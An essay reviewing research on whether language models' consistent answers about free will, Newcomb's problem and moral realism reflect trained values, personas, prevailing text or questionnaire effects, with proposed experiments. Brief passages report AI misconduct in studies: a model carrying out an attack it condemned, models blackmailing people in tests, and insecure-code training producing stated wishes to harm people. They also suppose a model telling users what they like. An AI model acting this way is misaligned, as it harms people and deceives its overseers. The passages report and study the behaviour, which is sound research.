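Advice can affect what people do even if it doesn't reflect a value in the model. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues published an experiment with 767 Americans who judged either the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley problem. Each participant first read a short argument that ChatGPT had written, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some were told it came from a chatbot, others that it came from a moral adviser.

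Participants' judgments moved towards the argument they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Most underestimated the effect, and about 80% said they would have given the same answer without the advice. ChatGPT had argued for both sides when the researchers asked it the question several times.

The experiment measured one judgment about an imaginary case, right after the participant read the advice. It doesn't show that the change lasted or that anyone behaved differently. ChatGPT has also changed a great deal since 2023, and many users now talk a problem through with a chatbot instead of reading a single paragraph. A longer exchange could be more persuasive or could give users more chances to object.

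If the effect does hold for current chatbots, a consistent model would influence public opinion more than an inconsistent one. Suppose reading an argument moves support for pulling the switch by 10 points toward the side it argues for. A chatbot that argues for each side half the time changes many individual judgments but leaves overall support unchanged, while one that always argues for pulling the switch raises overall support by 10 points. When most chatbots give the same answer, users who move to a competitor will usually be influenced in the same direction.

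### Which stated positions predict conduct

What a model calls right most clearly matches what it says it would do, at least when the question is whether to report a crime, but both are only statements. The evidence for a match is weaker when the comparison is closer to action. A model's questionnaire values may slightly predict its choices between prepared pieces of advice. Its willingness to discuss a bad rule barely predicts whether it will help someone break it. Claude Mythos 5 condemned an attack but still carried one out.

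The link between stated positions and action is better established for training, as Claude Sonnet 4's training on advice shows. But that result is about what training changes, so we can't infer from it whether a model's existing answers would have predicted its misconduct. A model that sometimes blackmails people in a test may well condemn blackmail when asked.

None of these studies covers free will, moral realism or Newcomb's problem, the last of which would be the easiest to test. Researchers could give a model a task that takes points to finish, and let it earn them by playing a prisoner's dilemma against either an exact copy of itself or an unrelated program. A model that says it would take one box because its choice is evidence of what the predictor did should cooperate more with the copy than with the unrelated program. If it cooperates equally with both, it may just be cooperative,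 and if it defects against both, its answer to Newcomb's problem has not carried over into its actions.

Free will is harder to test because people with opposite views often act alike. Suppose a model moderates an online forum and a user posts threats. A compatibilist would suspend the user because the user is responsible for the threats. A sceptic would probably do the same to protect everyone else. The two would differ more over whether the user owes an apology or deserves a punishment that protects nobody, so a test should use cases like those. Moral realism has even fewer consequences for conduct, since someone who thinks that moral facts exist and someone who thinks people invented morality can both refuse to lie. A model could still hold the view it states about realism even if that view made no difference to its behaviour.

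## What consistent answers show about a model's values

A model that affirms moral realism in every conversation may hold that view, but there are other possible explanations. Training may have given the model a value, or the model may be repeating the prevailing view in its training text, speaking as a character who would hold the view, or following the better argument. The questionnaire itself may also have produced the answer. The same explanations could apply to the compatibilist answers most models give on free will, and to the models that take one box in Newcomb's problem. More than one explanation can be true of the same answer.

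### Training has loaded a value

On this explanation, training has given the model a stable tendency that guides what it says, recommends and does. The explanation doesn't require the model to feel anything. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, fitted a single ranking to some of a model's choices, and their evidence is that it also predicts the choices they held back.

Lazar sets a higher standard for moral character. A model must understand enough to know right from wrong, and it must be disposed to act in line with that understanding. Its view of morality must also be coherent enough for both to persist in situations unlike those in its training.

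Post-training seems to make preferences more orderly. On the ladder test of coherence, the base model GLM 4.5 Base scored 10%, while the best post-trained models scored between 70% and 80%. Part of the gap may exist because base models follow instructions badly. Lazar suspects that post-trained models are coherent mainly on subjects close to their alignment training, and that elsewhere they revert to the base model's jumbled preferences. His group has not tested this yet.

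If he is right, a model could have a real value concerning honesty and none concerning determinism. The value closest to compatibilism, which is not itself a value, would be a tendency to hold people responsible. That tendency should show in what the model writes about wrongdoers, even if nobody mentions free will. One-boxing is more obviously connected to a value, a preference for cooperation, but a model with that preference should also cooperate with programs that are nothing like itself.

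### The model repeats the prevailing view

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the idea that a language model is a cultural technology like a library. On this view, a model passes on what people have written, and its sentences get their meaning from those writers. It can therefore give compatibilist answers without being a compatibilist, just as a library can be full of compatibilist books.

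This explains the compatibilist majority quite well, since it needs only a common view in the text and a tendency to give the most common answer. It explains new material less well. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models seem able to name things nobody has written about, such as part of a picture they have just drawn in keyboard characters. Such a name can't get its meaning from earlier text. One solution they consider is that models do have attitudes such as intentions.

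In the less familiar version of Newcomb's problem, with $1,001 in the opaque box, Grok still chooses one box, which fits this explanation, but DeepSeek switches to two boxes, which does not. Two models can therefore give the same answer to the standard problem for different reasons.

### A character gives the answer

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character. The novels, interviews and biographies in its training text give it a huge range of characters to play. The prompt narrows the range, and each new line of dialogue narrows it further, as in improvised theatre. In their view it is "role-play all the way down", meaning that the character can have beliefs and goals within the story but the model producing it has none.

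Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it chooses an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot merely gives answers that fit its earlier ones, then names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object. They add that the chatbot could record its choice in a hidden monologue. Many current models do write out reasoning before they reply.

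Researchers could play the same game with philosophical positions. They would ask a model to settle on an ethical theory without naming it, ask a few questions about the theory, and then generate the final answer many times. If the model named virtue ethics in some runs and consequentialism in others, that would show it had not settled on either. The game would work poorly for free will, because models so rarely choose libertarianism that they would probably name compatibilism every time, whether or not they had settled on it.

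#### One character among many

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, but the models people now use have had extensive post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to these models in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They freely attribute beliefs and values to the Assistant but are wary of attributing them to the network. Lazar similarly describes the base model as a mixture of billions of possible personas, one of which post-training makes prominent.

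On this account, training on a reply should make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it, even on unrelated subjects. Marks and colleagues cite several results that fit. Models that learned to write insecure code in answer to simple requests also began to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code, presumably because a harmless person might also write such code on request. Models that learned to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, as though it were still the nineteenth century.

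A model could come to favor compatibilism this way without any training on free will. Developers reward patient, balanced, well-informed replies, and people who write like that may be compatibilists more often than libertarians. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on recipes written by a priest and another on recipes written by a physicist, then asking both about free will. If their answers differed, that would support the persona explanation, because neither copy would have read anything new about free will.

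#### Playing a character or being one

The draft paper *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) uses the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between playing a character and realising it. A model realises a character if it actually has the character's mental states. If a model never drops the character, its behaviour is exactly what those mental states would produce, and an observer gains nothing by calling it role-play. Explaining the behaviour as a persona then no longer conflicts with the claim that the model has values.

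Marks and colleagues report evidence that emotional conversations can move a model away from its usual Assistant behaviour. If a model stopped being a compatibilist after an hour of intimate conversation, we would have reason to think the view belonged to a character it had been playing. But nobody knows how persistent a character has to be before the model counts as realising it rather than merely playing it. Berger and Dung warn that role-play is hard to test for this reason, and because writers who appeal to it often make different predictions about the same case.

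### The model has followed the better argument

Models may favour compatibilism because they can tell that its rivals face worse objections. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives some reasons for optimism about this ability. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so AI systems could make progress quickly, and they could plausibly copy whatever lets people know philosophical truths.

There is evidence that models already analyse moral problems well. In an earlier benchmark, the best models scored about 60% to 70% when their analyses of moral cases were graded against criteria written by philosophers. Lazar and a colleague thought these scores might reflect the task more than the models' ability, because the philosophers had received different instructions. When they asked models to write the criteria too, the models scored as high as 89%.

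But skill at moral analysis doesn't explain why models agree. Lazar's group counts a response as competent if it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, without assuming that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. By that standard, a compatibilist and a sceptic about free will could both do very well. Good reasoning would lead nearly every model to the same view only if the arguments for that view were much stronger than the disagreement among philosophers suggests.

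A model's written argument may also have little to do with its answer. Studies have found that whether a model's written reasoning is valid can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its final answer is correct. Millière and Buckner distinguish learned associations, such as completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", from general procedures that work on any subject, such as inferring B from "A" and "if A, then B". Networks trained on formal tasks can learn general procedures, but in models trained on ordinary text, knowledge of the world can override them when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion.

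Researchers could look for this in arguments about free will. One well-known pattern runs as follows:

1. Nobody has any choice about A.
2. Nobody has any choice about the fact that A leads to B.
3. So nobody has any choice about B.

Researchers could ask a model whether this argument is valid: no one has a choice about A, no one has a choice about the fact that A leads to B, so no one has a choice about B. They would ask once with only the letters, and once with the distant past as A and a person's action as B. Some compatibilists reject this inference, but then they should reject it in both versions. A model that accepts the version with letters and rejects the other is probably judging the argument by its conclusion.

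### The questionnaire produces the answer

Adding "No preference" or "cannot say" to the options affects how models answer, which suggests that a forced choice produces an answer even if the model has no view.

Confidence scores are similarly hard to interpret. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that researchers have no good way to infer how strongly a model believes a proposition from the probability it gives a token. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% when asked whether people have free will, it may be 95% confident that they do, or it may only slightly favour that view but be almost certain to answer "yes" because it leans that way.

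Lazar defends forced choice for some purposes. Models give certain numbers more often because those numbers are common in the training text, so asking for a rating can be worse than counting choices between two options. He adds that his group's forced choices were not meant to predict what models would do in the real world.

The questionnaire is a good explanation of some apparent compatibilism, but a poor one of one-boxing, which has been more stable.

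### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Rewording | Change of persona | Retraining | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded value | Answer stays the same | Leaning still shows in choices the persona leaves open | Answer changes if training rewards different priorities | Advice and actions fit the answer |
| Prevailing view | Answer changes if the wording is typical of a different group of writers | Model gives the usual view of people like the persona | Answer follows the balance of views in the new text | No particular fit |
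| Character | Answer stays the same while the character does | Answer becomes the new character's | Answer can change after training on unrelated subjects | Actions fit while the character lasts |
| Better argument | Answer stays the same if the argument is unaffected | Model can voice another view but still judges the arguments the same way | Answer returns if reasoning ability stays intact | Actions fit if the model also acts on reasons |
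| Questionnaire | Answer changes with options, order or format | No consistent effect | Answer changes if the model learns to handle the format differently | No fit |

The first column shows why consistent answers are only weak evidence of a loaded value. Suppose a researcher treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, for simplicity, and starts by giving each a 20% probability. The questionnaire explanation gives an answer a 30% chance of staying the same when the question is reworded, and each of the others gives it a 90% chance. If the answer stays the same, the probability of a loaded value rises only from 20% to 23%.

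Suppose the researcher also finds that the model's advice fits its answer. The chance of this finding might be 80% if the explanation is a loaded value, 70% if it is a character, 60% if it is a better argument, 20% if it is a prevailing view and 10% if it is the questionnaire. A loaded value is then 34% likely, a character 30% and a better argument 26%. These inputs are invented, but they show that evidence about conduct can make two explanations unlikely while leaving the other three similarly likely.

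Retraining could distinguish a model that repeats the prevailing view in its training text from one that follows arguments. If researchers reversed the balance of views in that text but kept the quality of the arguments equal, only the first should change sides. Training on recipes would help identify the influence of a character.

### When "belief" and "value" are the right words

Knowing what caused an answer doesn't settle what to call that cause. Some philosophers define beliefs and desires by what they dispose someone to do. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses a version taken from Robert Stalnaker. In this version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Inferring either one from behaviour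 therefore requires an assumption about the other. For example, taking an umbrella shows that someone believes it will rain only if we assume they want to stay dry.

Lederman and Mahowald define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, very simple creatures could have beliefs and desires, and a system need not be conscious to have them. GPT-4o would value a car at about $3,000 if the hypothesis that it does so explained its choices well, whatever was happening inside the network.

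#### Looking inside the model

Representationalists require internal states that stand for things in the world and play the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from such theories. The states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five, though perhaps to varying degrees.

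One of Millière and Buckner's main examples is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers trained a second, simpler program, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and it was wrong about a square only 1.7% of the time. When researchers altered the model's internal record of a square, the model's next move changed to fit the altered board. Millière and Buckner also mention later work suggesting that the model relies on many local rules, some of them conflicting, so even a representation that works may be messy.

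A belief has to do more than represent. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four tests that an internal state should pass:

- Accuracy: the state is true on subjects where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it fits logically with the system's other beliefs.
- Uniformity: states of the same kind occur across different subjects.
- Use: the system typically relies on it in producing output.

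Accuracy is hard to measure for philosophical positions, because questions like free will have no agreed answer. Researchers would first have to find a signal in the model that marks statements as true on settled subjects, then check for the same signal when the model reads "Free will is compatible with determinism", and then alter the signal to see whether the model's advice about blame changed. Existing methods aren't ready for this. In work that Millière and Buckner describe, probes that had learned to identify true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

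#### Whether a model's goals are its own

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models represent the world, but leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. Some of the best evidence that models do comes from coding agents, which plan, test and correct their own work. But users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and training and prompts may have produced a mix of tendencies with no clear order of priority. The lack of memory is weaker evidence against beliefs and desires in products that store information about their users.

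Patrick Butlin, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, accepts that many of these systems are agents but sets a stricter standard for desires. To have desires, a system must use its goals in practical reasoning and must have learned a coherent, integrated set of them. Most current agents do not meet this standard because designers specify their goals. A model could therefore reliably recommend growth over connection without, by this standard, desiring anyone's growth.

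Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to attributing beliefs or desires to models is that slight changes to a prompt can greatly change their behaviour. One of the two replies they suggest is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. If so, a statement such as "this model is a compatibilist" would describe a population of agents, and an answer given in 60% of a model's runs would be more like a view held by 60% of philosophers than it first appeared.

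The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. But if so, its compatibilist answers are better evidence of what it expects users to like than of its view of free will. The reply could also explain away any inconsistency as a lie. It would be more convincing if researchers could predict the model's answers from a user's known opinions.

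The descriptive claim that training loads values into a model can be true even if the model has no desires, because it is a claim only about systematic leanings.

### The sceptical case and the replies

Some sceptics regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category error. Millière and Buckner note that others accept it as a useful fiction that makes conversation easier. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intention, and that it can't plausibly have them. If they are right, a model that prints "People have free will" has not asserted anything.

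One reply is that words get their reference from a community's history of using them. A person can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him, so perhaps a model can too, if it counts as part of the community. Another reply is that a model could have beliefs even if its output meant nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who pronounces French sentences without knowing French. We may doubt that this person means anything by the sentences, but they certainly have beliefs.

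Sceptics also argue that models learn only from text and have no contact with the things words stand for. This is a stronger reason to doubt that they understand "rainbow" than to doubt that they understand "free will". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, as reported by Millière and Buckner, argue that some meaningful concepts, such as justice, have no clear object in the world. Their meaning comes from their connections with other concepts, and text contains plenty of evidence about those connections. Critics reply that a model may learn which words go together without grasping which ideas follow from which.

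A further objection is that models only memorise their training data. Goldstein and Levinstein respond with another result from the Othello research. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and researchers removed all the games that began with one particular move from the training data. The model played just as well in those games. This shows that a network can generalise beyond its examples in a game with fixed rules, but it is weaker evidence about philosophy, where nobody can check a position against rules.

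### The objection that everything is loaded

Everything a model writes depends on its training, including the statement that 17 is prime. One objection to calling a model's values "loaded" is that the word would then apply to every answer and wouldn't distinguish between them. People's opinions also depend on their upbringing, and we don't usually describe the arithmetic they learned from their parents as loaded.

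The word becomes informative when we compare what different training would have produced. Let t stand for a way of training a model, and consider only those that produce models equally good at questions with known answers. For an answer a to an open question, a simple measure is

loading(a) = max_t P(a | t) − min_t P(a | t)

If every such method produces a model that calls 17 prime, the loading is zero. If one method produces a model that chooses compatibilism 85% of the time and another produces one that chooses it 40% of the time, the loading is 45 percentage points. These figures are invented, but the experiments with WildChat and Alpaca found differences of this kind in answers about immigration.

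The restriction to equally good models is necessary because a developer could train a model to deny that 17 is prime. It is also the definition's weak point, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and history but bad at philosophy, so a change in its view of free will might come from worse reasoning. The measure also misses values that nearly all human writing supports. If every available text condemns torture for amusement, training on a different selection of those texts won't show that the model learned the condemnation from them.

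A model can learn to answer a certain way from training text that only describes that behavior. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, a model was trained on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Similarly, training on articles that report that chatbots are compatibilists could conceivably make later chatbots more likely to be compatibilists.

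For compatibilism and one-boxing, researchers have yet to publish the comparison that the measure requires.

### Whether agreement could support the view itself

Lazar asks whether we would learn anything about morality if models with different training converged on similar representations of moral concepts. Models are trained on a great deal of bad moral reasoning, so if they converge on good moral reasoning, something other than the quantity of text must explain it.

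Agreement among models supports a view only if the models would have been less likely to agree had the view been false. If models would favour compatibilism whether or not it is true, because it is the most common view in their training text, their agreement is not evidence for it.

Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that we can partly check even safety predictions and political forecasts against events, but we can never check ethical claims this way. We can observe where a consensus forms, but that doesn't establish that the consensus is right.

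Agreement may be better evidence about how people use words than about the rest of a philosophical question. If people use "free" the way compatibilists say they do, a system that has read trillions of words is well placed to detect it. It has no similar advantage in judging whether a criminal ultimately deserves to suffer, because widespread use of the word "deserve" doesn't show that anyone deserves to suffer.

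### Doing philosophy as humans do

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more interested in how AI systems extend human concepts than in which positions they hold. Carlsmith uses "human-like philosophy" to mean philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. An AI system needs both the ability and the disposition to do philosophy this way.

The method is roughly what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. A person proposes a principle and tests it against their intuitions about unusual cases. They may give up an intuition if it conflicts with an otherwise attractive principle. The aim is a set of principles and judgements that fit together. Carlsmith compares this with the problem a model faces in unfamiliar situations, because both require using past examples to judge new ones.

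For free will, the method would test whether a model applies compatibilism consistently or only repeats the term. Suppose the model says that people act freely when they do what they want without external compulsion. A researcher then describes someone acting on desires that a scientist secretly implanted. The definition seems to count this person as free, though many people would disagree. The model could keep the definition and accept that the person is free, or add a condition about where desires come from. Either could be reasonable, but the model should then apply its decision to advertising, indoctrination and perhaps its own training. A model that had only learned the label would probably endorse the definition and deny that the person is free, without revising either answer.

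There may be no objectively correct way to extend moral concepts. Carlsmith's example is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. Different ways of extending the same concepts could give different answers, and people may care about following a particular way because it is theirs. Teaching that way to an AI system would be more like raising someone in a culture than like teaching mathematics. Carlsmith concedes that humans also differ in how they reflect, so developers would have to decide whose way to teach.

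Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of human-like philosophy by default, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. A superintelligent system could know exactly how humans would extend the concept of manipulation to a new kind of influence, and not care. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* questions the optimism about capability, because AI systems might surpass people in most fields while remaining poor at philosophy, and by then it could be too late to stop.

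If Carlsmith is right that the method itself may be contingent, a model could follow the better argument and still have values loaded by training. A model that gives great weight to simple principles will tend towards consequentialism, and one that gives more weight to intuitions about particular cases will more often reject pushing the man off the bridge. Each would be following the better argument by a standard it got from training.
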